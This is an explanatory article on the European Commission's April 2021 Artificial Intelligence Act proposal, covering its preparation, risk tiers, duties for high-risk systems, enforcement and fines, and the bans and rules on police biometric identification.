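# The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act

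## How the proposal was prepared and presented

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, published a draft law called the Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission sorted uses of AI by their risk to people's safety and rights. It proposed to ban a few uses, set conditions for a larger group that it called high-risk, make companies tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and leave nearly everything else alone. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states still had to amend and agree on the draft, which took until 2024.

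### The launch

Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton presented the proposal in Brussels. Vestager, a former deputy prime minister of Denmark, was the executive vice-president in charge of digital policy and also the competition commissioner. Breton, a former French finance minister who had run the IT company Atos before joining the Commission, was responsible for the internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between EU countries.

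Vestager and Breton emphasized different things in that day's press release, the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). Vestager called trust in AI "a must, not a nice to have" and said the EU was leading the way to new global norms, with rules that would apply only where safety and fundamental rights were at stake. Breton talked more about industry. He called AI "a means, not an end", said it had existed for decades but had gained new capabilities from computing power, and wanted Europe to be strong in it "from the lab to the market". He also told reporters that Europe would be the first continent to give guidelines for AI, according to VOA News' *European Union Moves to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

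In *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, Vestager explained that the Commission had focused on what people use AI for rather than on the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. She also spoke openly about the commercial motive, saying that Europe might not have led the last wave of digitalisation but could lead the next one, which would run on industrial data.

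The Commission presented the proposal alongside an updated coordinated plan with the member states and a proposed regulation covering machinery from robots to lawnmowers. The plan, first published in 2018, directs EU and national money into AI research, computing capacity and testing facilities. The AI rules would deal with the safety risks of the AI system, and the machinery rules with fitting that system safely into the machine. A manufacturer would still need only one conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

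### How an EU regulation comes about

The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot adopt them. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, its proposal goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each can amend the text, and both must agree on the same version before it becomes law.

A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets goals that each country writes into its own law, usually with some variation. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* that introduces the proposal, the Commission justified choosing a regulation by the need for the same definition of AI, list of bans and way of classifying systems across the EU. It left member states some freedom in how they organised supervision.

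The process took three years. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, had told Tech Monitor in the week before the launch that it would take at least two.

### Three years of preparation

The work started in 2018, when the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, revised after more than 500 submissions. The guidelines were voluntary and set seven requirements for AI systems: human control, reliability and safety, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. More than 350 organisations then tested a checklist the group had based on these requirements.

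The 2021 proposal turned much of this list into binding duties for high-risk systems, on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A draft that leaked shortly before the launch, reproduced by the French law site hervecausse.info in *Regulation on a European approach for artificial intelligence* (2021), helps to explain why some items were left out of these duties. Its drafters reasoned that EU data protection law already gave full legal effect to the principle of privacy, and they left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct for companies.

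The political push came from Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019. Before taking office, she had promised action on AI within her first 100 days. Informa Connect's *The New EU AI and Data Strategy* (2020) described this as a pledge to put forward legislation, while Agence Europe's *Commission is finalising its proposals on artificial intelligence and data* described it as a pledge to present a strategy. Within the 100 days, on 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper, a policy document that sets out options for discussion. It proposed the bill almost 17 months into her term.

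The Commission's White Paper aimed to get more organisations to use AI and to deal with the risks of some uses. It did not settle what to do about facial recognition in public places. Earlier leaked drafts had suggested a ban of three to five years, but the idea had since disappeared, according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021). IAPP's *Europe aims to take global lead with strategies on AI, data* reported that the Commission instead asked for a broad debate on which circumstances might justify exceptions to existing limits.

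A public consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 replies, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 152 from academic and research institutions. The Commission reported that a large majority saw gaps in existing law or a need for new law, and that most preferred rules based on risk to blanket rules for all AI. Many asked for a narrow and precise definition of AI. More than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted companies to assess high-risk systems themselves beforehand and authorities to check them afterwards.

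The respondents chose to reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to European opinion at large. They do show that businesses were not united against regulation, though the big American firms were wary. Google had argued that existing rules and self-regulation would be enough in most cases. Science|Business reported that Microsoft also wanted the EU to rely on existing law, but accepted that the law should require developers to disclose their systems' limits, at least in high-risk uses.

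Parliament also wanted a law. It cannot propose one itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. On 20 October 2020 it adopted resolutions on AI covering ethics, liability and copyright, and attached the full text of the regulation it wanted to the ethics resolution. Earlier that month the European Council, the body of national heads of state and government, had asked for a clear way to determine which AI applications count as high-risk.

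### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

Before the Commission proposes a major law, its staff write an impact assessment, which covers the problem, the possible remedies and their costs. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body inside the Commission, examines the draft. The Board has no say over policy, but the Commission cannot put forward an initiative that comes with an impact assessment until the Board has given a positive opinion, with or without reservations.

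The AI team failed at its first attempt. It submitted its draft on 18 November 2020, the Board met on 16 December, and the opinion was negative. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) gave three main reasons:

- The draft did not make clear how the AI law would fit with other initiatives, above all the planned rules on liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm.
- It described the legal form of the options but not their content, left some options out and did not explain why it had discarded others.
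- It did not show how large the costs would be for the systems that the law would cover, or whether fixed costs could shut small firms out of the market.

In its detailed comments, the Board asked on what basis the Commission had chosen exactly four practices to ban, how anyone could reliably identify a high risk in complex, changing and unpredictable systems, and how a list of high-risk uses that officials could extend later would give companies legal certainty. It also asked for a fairer account of minority views in the consultation, and for an assessment of the risk that developers would build some high-risk applications outside Europe.

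The staff submitted a revised draft on 23 February 2021, and this time the Board approved it, in an opinion dated 22 March (the Commission's memorandum gives 21 March). The Board noted substantial improvements but complained that the staff still had not given the sources for their cost figures, which made it hard to judge whether the costs would keep out small firms and newcomers. The draft's estimated costs to business look modest, at €6,000 to €7,000 up front for each AI application and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance.

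Commission staff gave no figures for the benefits, marking every one, from fewer violations of rights to greater trust, as impossible to quantify or impossible to quantify directly. That is defensible, since nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on a wrongful refusal of asylum. But it means the case for the law rested on a judgement about rights and trust, together with an uncertain cost estimate, rather than on a calculation showing that the benefits exceeded the costs.

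### The options and the choice of "3+"

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) compared these options:

| Option | What the EU would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a voluntary labelling scheme |
| 2 | Regulate sector by sector, as problems arise |
| 3 | Pass one law for all sectors, with binding duties for high-risk AI only |
| 3+ | The same, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
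| 4 | Pass one law with binding duties for all AI, whatever the risk |

The Commission chose option 3+. It argued mainly that serious harm to safety or rights was likely only in some uses of AI, so duties confined to those uses would bring most of the benefit and spare everyone else the expense. Under option 4, the maker of a spam filter would have carried the same kind of burden as the maker of software that screens job applicants. The Commission also expected that a single law would remove member states' incentive to pass their own, and that buyers would trust AI more once the riskiest systems had to pass a check.

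The "plus" adds little legal force. A company whose system is not high-risk could follow some or all of the high-risk requirements and advertise that it does, but nobody could require it to. The proposal's effect therefore depends almost entirely on which systems count as high-risk, which is why the Board had pressed the drafters on that question.

### Why a law about rights is a market law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights. The Commission therefore based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works.

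Some member states were already considering national rules on AI. The Commission argued that if each wrote its own, a company would face different requirements in each country and would not know in advance which applied to its product. Goods and services containing AI would then stop moving freely across the EU market, which a single set of EU rules would prevent. This argument was mostly a forecast, since the Commission pointed to rules under consideration and not to existing barriers.

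The choice of a market basis shaped the whole law. It meant addressing concerns about discrimination or police power by setting conditions that a product must meet before it goes on sale, like those for toys or lifts. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and to a lesser degree on the organisation that uses it. The rules are meant to protect people affected by these systems, such as someone refused a loan, but give them hardly any rights to exercise. The Commission argued that better documentation and traceability would help such people use the legal remedies they already had.

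The proposal's limits on when the police may scan faces in the street have little to do with trade in software. The Commission therefore added a second legal basis, Article 16 of the same treaty, which covers data protection. It applied to the proposal's specific rules on personal data, notably those on remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database). The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), issued by the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, stressed that the proposal as a whole had important consequences for data protection.

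### The leaked draft

The second legal basis seems to have been added late. On 14 April 2021, a week before the launch, Heikkilä (2021) reported on a draft she had obtained, in the Politico article *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence*. The text that circulated that week cites only Article 114. It is 81 pages long and, according to Tech Monitor, dates from January. If so, the drafters wrote it between the Scrutiny Board's rejection and the second submission. It reads like a work in progress, with alternatives in square brackets and a note to add a list of products.

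The draft already had the main structure of bans, high-risk duties and voluntary codes, but its four bans differed slightly from the final four. It prohibited "indiscriminate surveillance", but treated remote biometric identification in public places as a high-risk use that needed an authorisation. It also exempted public authorities from three of the bans, on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and surveillance, when a law allowed the practice for public security with suitable safeguards.

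Critics objected to that exemption at once. Sarah Chander of the digital rights group EDRi told Tech Monitor that bans with such an exemption were not really bans. Others criticized the definition of AI, which depended on a list of programming techniques. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, would have preferred one based on a system's properties or possible results. She also remarked that people leak drafts partly to see how others react.

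The fines also changed. In the leaked text, the maximum was €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, the same ceiling as in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Both numbers were in brackets, so the drafters had not settled them. On the eve of the launch, the Reuters article *EU set to ratchet up AI fines to 6% of turnover* (Foo, 2021) reported that a revised draft had raised the maximum to €30 million or 6%, the figures the Commission published. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for using a banned system rose from €400 million to €600 million. The revised draft also lowered the ceiling for giving false information from 4% of turnover to 2%.

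## The risk tiers and the duties attached to them

### What the proposal covers

Article 3 of the proposal defines an AI system as software that, for objectives people have set, generates outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The developer must also have used at least one technique listed in Annex I, which covers machine learning, systems that reason from logic or stored knowledge, and statistical and search methods. The Commission could update this list itself unless Parliament or the Council objected.

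The proposal's definition of AI covers a great deal of ordinary software. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) observes that the definition may not cover all software but captures some features of most of it. The proposal would attach no new duties to most of that software.

The law would apply to any provider that sells an AI system in the EU or puts one into service there, wherever the provider is based. It would also apply to users in the EU, meaning the organisations or professionals that use a system, not the people it affects. Providers and users abroad would have to comply too if anyone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, if a Dutch bank pays a firm in India to score loan applicants, the firm would have to comply even if the software never leaves its servers. Otherwise, companies could escape the rules by sending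 the work abroad.

The law would exempt AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. A navigation system that a company sells to both armies and delivery firms would still be covered, because its purpose is not exclusively military.

### Four tiers

At the launch, Vestager described the proposal as a pyramid, with most AI at the wide bottom and the bans at the narrow top.

| Tier | One of Vestager's examples | What follows |
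|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous | A ban |
| High risk | Software that filters job applications | Permission to sell, if the system meets set requirements and passes a conformity assessment |
| Limited risk | A chatbot that helps someone book a ticket | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No new duties |

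The pyramid slightly simplifies the proposal. The Commission's explanatory memorandum names only three levels, grouping low and minimal risk together, and the tiers can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviewed job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to disclose that it was a machine.

A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The same text-analysis software could be minimal-risk if it is meant to sort customer emails and high-risk if it is meant to sort job applications.

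### Two routes into the high-risk tier

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in more than one way, including under existing EU product safety law. Annex II lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. If the law lets the manufacturer check the product alone, the AI system in it is not high-risk on this basis.

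The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation of people
- management and operation of critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
- access to essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
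- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the listed uses are high-risk. These include software that decides whom a university admits, but not software that plans its lecture timetable. Every listed use is high-risk automatically, so a provider cannot avoid this classification by showing that its own product is harmless.

Under Article 7 the Commission could add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight areas, and only if they posed at least as much risk as the uses already there. The Commission had to consider, among other things, how many people a system could harm, whether they could opt out, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. The limit to eight areas partly answers the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's worry about a list that officials could extend later, since companies outside those areas knew that the Commission could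 not add their systems. It also meant that extending the law to uses its drafters had not foreseen could be slow. If companion chatbots had turned out to be dangerous, for instance, no area would obviously have covered them, and the EU would have needed to amend the law.

By late November 2021, the presidency of the Council of the EU had rewritten all of Article 6, which contained the classification rules, to make their logic clearer (Council of the EU, 2021).

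The proposal could be confusing, as its treatment of cars shows. Vestager named the software in self-driving cars as an example of high-risk AI. Yet Article 2(2) leaves cars, aircraft, trains, tractors and ship equipment to their own safety laws, and only Article 84, on reviewing the AI law, would apply to them directly. The Commission proposed to amend those safety laws so that anyone writing detailed rules under them would have to take the high-risk requirements into account. Vestager's label was correct, but carmakers would have had no new duties when the AI law took effect.

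### The requirements for high-risk systems

Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system must achieve, and the provider has to make sure that it does.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative, error-free and complete data for training and testing, and examine it for bias |
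| 11 | Write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs of the system's operation |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions that cover accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, and protect the system against errors and attacks |

Most of the requirements for high-risk systems are goals rather than measurable limits. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate. Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it "is judged acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. In most cases it would be the provider.

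Article 10 appears to require datasets to be complete and free of errors, which real datasets rarely are. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, asks only that data be "sufficiently" complete and error-free for the system's purpose. The difference matters to providers because breaching Article 10 carries the same maximum fine as using a banned system.

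To find out whether a system treats an ethnic minority worse than others, a developer needs to know who belongs to that minority, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 10 of the proposal would let providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers of other systems could not rely on this exception to run the same check.

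Users have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control, use relevant input data, and stop using the system if something serious goes wrong. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the Commission had weakened the leaked draft's requirements on human oversight. The leaked draft required users to ensure that staff could disregard the system without fear of negative consequences. The published text lets users organise their own resources as long as they follow the instructions, so they would have little to do if the provider's instructions were undemanding.

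### Self-assessment, standards and registration

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and monitoring plan against the requirements, signs a declaration, and attaches the CE marking already found on toys and appliances sold in the EU. It must keep the paperwork for ten years. Biometric identification is the exception and may require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess conformity. For AI in a product such as a medical device, the notified body that examines the device also examines the AI as part of the product's usual check.

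If someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, it needs a new assessment. Systems that keep learning after the sale do not need one for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance.

Providers can show that they meet the requirements by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that turns a law's general goals into specifications. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission planned to ask two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for AI. The EU's toy safety law already has such standards for trampolines and children's chemistry sets.

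Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must also enter it in a public EU database. The entry must include the instructions for use unless the system is for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

### An example: software that screens CVs

If a Canadian company sells software that ranks job applications, and a German supermarket chain uses it, the company is the provider and the chain is the user. The software is an AI system because the company trained it on past applications and it outputs recommendations. The proposal applies to the company because it is selling in the EU, and if it has no importer, it must appoint a representative there. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists screening job applications under employment.

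The company would have to foresee that a busy recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications, and design or document the software to make that less likely. It would have to check its data for bias, for example from employers having hired mostly men for warehouse jobs in the past. The instructions would have to state how accurate the software is and how well it performs for the groups of people employers will use it on. A recruiter would have to be able to ignore or reverse a ranking.

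Once satisfied, the company declares that its software complies, attaches the CE marking and registers the product. No outside body examines it first. The supermarket chain can then start using the software according to its instructions.

The company must keep collecting data on how the software performs. If it learns that the software has been marking down women in breach of EU equality law, it must correct the fault, or withdraw or recall the product. It must also tell the authorities as soon as it establishes a likely link between the software and the breach, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the problem. If the supermarket chain altered the software to decide which employees to dismiss, the chain would become the provider and take on all these duties.

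These duties hardly involve the job applicant. The proposal gives her no right to learn that software ranked her, unless she dealt with the system directly. The database would show her the product and its provider, but not whether the supermarket chain used it. An employer that built its own screening software would count as a provider and have to register it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this registration requirement could be an important tool for holding employers to account, though they expected companies to fight it in court as a threat to trade secrets.

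### Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes

Article 52 sets the transparency duties for Vestager's limited-risk tier. Providers of systems that interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI to infer emotions, or to sort people by traits such as age or ethnic origin using their biometric data, must tell the people exposed to it. Users who make deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic, must disclose that the content is artificial. There are exceptions for law enforcement, and the deepfake duty also has an exception where freedom of expression, the arts or science requires one.

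The deepfake rule has a large gap because the proposal's definition of "user" excludes personal, non-professional activity. The proposal would not require someone who made a fake video of a neighbour for private revenge to disclose that it was fake. The emotion recognition rule adds little in most cases, because data protection law already requires organisations to tell people when they process their personal data.

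### National enforcement and fines

Member states would choose the authorities that enforce the law. Financial supervisors would cover banks, and the authorities that already police medical devices or machinery would cover the AI inside them. A new European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would advise and coordinate but could not overrule anyone.

The national authorities would have strong formal powers. They could see all of a provider's training and test data, and its source code where they needed it to judge compliance. They could have a system withdrawn or recalled, even one that met every requirement, if it endangered people's safety or rights. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could demand the documentation and ask for technical tests.

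Article 71 sets three maximum fines. For companies, each is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Infringement | Maximum | With a turnover of €100 million | With a turnover of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a banned practice, or breaching the data requirements of Article 10 | €30 million or 6% | €30 million | €120 million |
| Breaching any other requirement or duty | €20 million or 4% | €20 million | €80 million |
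| Giving authorities or notified bodies false, incomplete or misleading information | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €40 million |

For the smaller company, 6% of turnover is only €6 million, so the fixed maximum of €30 million applies. It therefore risks a fine of 30% of its annual turnover, compared with 6% for the larger company. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover is above €500 million. Authorities would have to consider a company's size when setting the actual fine, which should protect small firms from the largest penalties. Each member state would decide whether to fine its own public bodies, so a welfare office that misused a high-risk system might pay nothing.

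### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A standard that names a test and a threshold gives an engineer much more guidance than a duty to reach "appropriate" accuracy. Providers could in theory ignore the standards and interpret the law themselves, but following the standards is cheaper and safer.

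Companies can afford to send experts to standards committees for years, while consumer groups struggle to keep up and most groups that represent people affected by AI have never worked on standards. Parliament cannot veto the standards these committees produce. Even a trampoline standard involves a judgement about how many injuries are acceptable, and a standard for hiring software might have to settle how large a gap between men's and women's success rates counts as bias. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warned that standards that decide questions of fundamental rights could invite a legal challenge to the whole system, because EU case law limits how far the Commission can hand its rule-making power to private bodies.

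I doubt that legislators should have written the technical details themselves, since they could hardly set error rates for every use in Annex III. Article 41 offered a middle way by letting the Commission write its own specifications where standards were missing or inadequate, or where fundamental rights needed more protection, but the Commission had shown no sign of wanting to use this power.

The European Commission justified self-assessment on the grounds that AI regulation was at an early stage, the industry was changing quickly, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. Existing certifiers knew about product safety, which prepared them poorly to judge whether software discriminates. The Commission also kept the power to require outside checks for more of the systems in Annex III later, once notified bodies had the capacity.

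These are fair reasons for not requiring thousands of audits before there were auditors to do them. But the shortage could continue, because few firms will train AI auditors if the law gives them almost nothing to audit. The Commission's argument also relied on strong enforcement after the sale, yet it estimated that supervision would take only 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state, or at most 675 across the 27 countries. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this dangerously optimistic, noting that the larger data protection authorities each had hundreds of staff.

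Complaints from the public could have partly made up for the shortage of inspectors. Under data protection law, people can complain to the regulator and go to court if it does nothing. The AI proposal gave them neither right, and only those with duties under it could challenge an authority's decisions.

### Could member states go further?

The proposal might also have prevented member states from filling its gaps with their own rules. When the EU fully harmonises an area, member states can no longer impose stricter rules there. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the proposal harmonised the rules for all AI systems, even though nearly all its duties concerned high-risk ones. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market, or make them accessible to disabled people, would have needed to fit its rule into narrow treaty exceptions and get the Commission's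 approval.

The proposal's effect on national rules about how organisations use AI was less clear. France, for example, already had transparency rules for public-sector algorithms, and these covered more than high-risk systems. The proposal preserved other national duties for users of high-risk systems but had no similar clause for users of other systems, so it was uncertain whether the French rules would survive.

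Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted the case for uniform rules on high-risk systems, for which the EU would set detailed requirements. Their objection is much harder to answer for other systems, because the recitals state the aim of preventing national restrictions on AI that the law does not explicitly authorise, while the EU was offering only voluntary codes for most AI.

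## The banned practices and the rules on biometric identification

Article 5 of the proposal bans four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. In slides for the Council of the EU, the Commission called the first three bans absolute because they have no exceptions. But each of these three bans applies only if all its conditions are met.

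### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal techniques, which a person is not conscious of, to materially distort their behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else.

These conditions leave out most of what people would call manipulation. Suppose a shopping app learns when a customer is tired and shows her offers that she would refuse if she were rested. She can see the offers, so the technique is not obviously subliminal, and she loses only money. The distortion must also be deliberate, so a video service that led teenagers to self-harm videos could argue that it had only tried to recommend what they liked.

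Even Vestager's own example of subliminal manipulation, the talking toy, fits badly, because the child can hear what the toy tells her. The toy fits better under Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI that exploits a group's vulnerability due to age or disability. This ban does not require a subliminal technique, though it has the same condition about physical or psychological harm. It does not cover other vulnerabilities, such as poverty, so a lender that used AI to find people desperate for cash would not breach it.

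*AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, concluded that the rules on manipulation covered only a very rare and narrow set of practices. The Commission answered that consumer and data protection law already dealt with many of the others. That is a fair reply to the worry that manipulative selling would go unpunished. But a toy that endangers children is also already illegal, under product safety law, so it is hard to think of a case in which these bans would have made much difference.

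### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) bans public authorities, and those acting for them, from using AI to rate people's trustworthiness over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to harmful treatment that is either unrelated to the setting the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour.

For example, a city could not use such a score to move people down the housing waiting list because of their speeding tickets, which have nothing to do with housing. The ban would probably not stop a tax office from checking people more closely if they had hidden income before.

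At the launch, Vestager described a citizen who gets a poor score for breaking traffic rules or paying the rent late. The score then affects how the authorities treat him or how a bank handles his loan application. The ban might cover a bank that relied on a government's score. It would not cover a bank that compiled its own score from the same information, although software for assessing creditworthiness would be high-risk.

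The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's data protection authorities, objected that social media and cloud companies also hold enough personal data to score people, and asked for a ban on all social scoring. By late November 2021 the presidency of the Council of the EU had extended the ban to private actors. Insurers could still have charged careless drivers more under the extended ban, because that treatment is related to their driving and can be proportionate. The Commission therefore didn't need to limit the ban to public authorities to protect ordinary insurers and lenders, and the limit mainly spared private companies that treated people unfairly.

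### Live identification by the police

Remote biometric identification screens many people at once, and the operator does not know beforehand who will be there. It can use faces, voices or ways of walking. A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner, by contrast, compares one face with one stored image.

Article 5(1)(d) bans the police from using remote biometric identification systems in real time in publicly accessible spaces. Real time means without significant delay. The spaces include streets, shops and stadiums, even those that require a ticket, but not websites. The ban covers only the use of these systems, so companies could still develop and sell them, including to police forces outside the EU.

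The police could use live identification where strictly necessary to:

- search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- find, identify or prosecute someone suspected of one of 32 listed offences, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least three years

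The 32 offences come from the law on the European Arrest Warrant, the EU's fast-track procedure for surrendering suspects from one member state to another. They include murder and terrorism, but also fraud and product piracy. The threshold is fairly easy to meet because it concerns the maximum sentence. In Germany, for instance, ordinary fraud carries up to five years in prison.

The police would also need a national law that allows live identification for that purpose, so the ban would remain complete in any country that passed no such law. A judge or an independent administrative authority would have to authorise each use in advance, after seeing evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. The police would have to limit the time and place of the search and the people they look for.

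In an urgent case, the police could start scanning and ask for authorisation during or after the search. The proposal set no deadline for that request, and Article 5 did not require them to delete the results if the judge refused.

### Three cases

| | Police scan a station live for a missing child | Police search last week's station footage for a suspect | A shopping centre scans its customers live |
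|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Article 5 ban apply? | Yes, but an exception allows the search | No, because it is not in real time | No, because the centre is not the police |
| Does the proposal require a judge or independent authority to approve? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the system high-risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What other law limits the use? | National law on live identification, and police data protection law | Police data protection law | The General Data Protection Regulation |

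The station's cameras have to check everyone's face to find one child. If 50,000 people pass through in a day and the system wrongly matches 0.1% of them, it will flag 50 people who are not the child. Even if it also finds her, 50 of its 51 alerts will be false. The Commission similarly said in its launch-day questions and answers, which EACCNY's *New rules for Artificial Intelligence* reprints, that a 0.1% error rate is a lot when it concerns tens of thousands of people. Article 14 therefore requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

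The police could search last week's footage without authorisation under the AI law, even for someone suspected of a minor offence, as long as the search met the strict necessity test in data protection law. They could also use the footage to identify people who had attended a protest. The proposal counts identification after a short delay as real time, so that nobody can evade the ban by waiting a moment, but it does not specify how short the delay must be.

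The European Commission pointed out that users other than the police, such as the shopping centre, had to follow the General Data Protection Regulation, which prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with some exceptions. One exception is explicit consent, which a shopping centre could hardly obtain from everyone who enters. The scan might well be illegal under that regulation, but the AI proposal would not prohibit it.

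### Who checks the systems?

Annex III classes systems for real-time and later remote identification as high-risk, whoever uses them. The Commission repeatedly said an outside body would check them. It described remote identification as the exception to self-assessment in its explanatory memorandum, and said in the launch-day answers in EACCNY that third-party assessment was "always required".

Despite that promise, Article 43(1) let a provider that had fully applied harmonised standards choose between assessing its own system and going to a notified body. The provider had to use a notified body only if it had not fully applied the standards, or if neither standards nor Commission specifications existed. A chart in *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021) shows the same two routes to the market.

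The standards had not yet been written in 2021, so providers of facial recognition systems would at first have needed outside checks. They could have checked their own systems once CEN and CENELEC had finished the standards. The final Act kept this arrangement.

### The campaign for a wider ban

In January 2021, months before the launch, 62 organisations called for limits on biometric surveillance. On 8 March, 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) supported them in a letter to von der Leyen, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*.

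On 1 April, 52 organisations wrote to the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, to explain why they thought existing law was failing (*Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices*, 2021). Companies and public bodies claimed that people had consented to the scans, while police forces relied on an exemption for strictly necessary uses. In Italy, campaigners had successfully challenged a system in Como, but Turin then introduced the same kind of surveillance. The organisations wanted a ban, without exceptions, on indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted biometric identification in public.

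The leaked draft alarmed them further, because it would have allowed remote identification in public if authorised. In a letter from 15 groups, EDRi (2021) warned that member states could easily meet the draft's conditions, and that it might legalise practices that data protection law prohibited. Forty MEPs wrote to the Commission on 15 April and 35 the next day. Reclaim Your Face counted 61 signatories in *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), because some had signed both letters. The campaign had also started a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if it gets a million signatures, and had collected almost 50,000.

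The published proposal prohibited live police identification in principle, which gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021) called this a small but significant step. It objected that the ban did not cover companies, public authorities other than the police, or later identification of the kind offered by Clearview AI, which matches faces against photos it has collected from the internet.

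In her reply to the MEPs on 10 May, von der Leyen (2021) agreed that unconditional use of these systems could make people feel constantly watched and deter them from demonstrating. But she argued that the technology could help visually impaired people, find missing children and stop terrorist attacks. She added that data protection law already prohibited remote identification in principle, that the proposal would complement that law, and that all such systems would undergo third-party assessment.

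Her strongest example was the missing child, since a complete ban would remove a tool that might save the child's life. The example of visually impaired people was much weaker, because an app that tells a blind man which of his friends has entered the room is not indiscriminate surveillance, and the ban campaigners wanted need not affect it. Her promise of third-party assessment also went beyond what Article 43 required. The German Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer responded in *AI proposal* that she had not convincingly answered the criticism that these systems wrongly report large numbers of innocent people.

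### The data protection authorities' opinion

Two days after the launch, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, welcomed the proposal but regretted that the Commission had not heeded calls for a moratorium on remote identification in public (Pingen, 2021, *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*).

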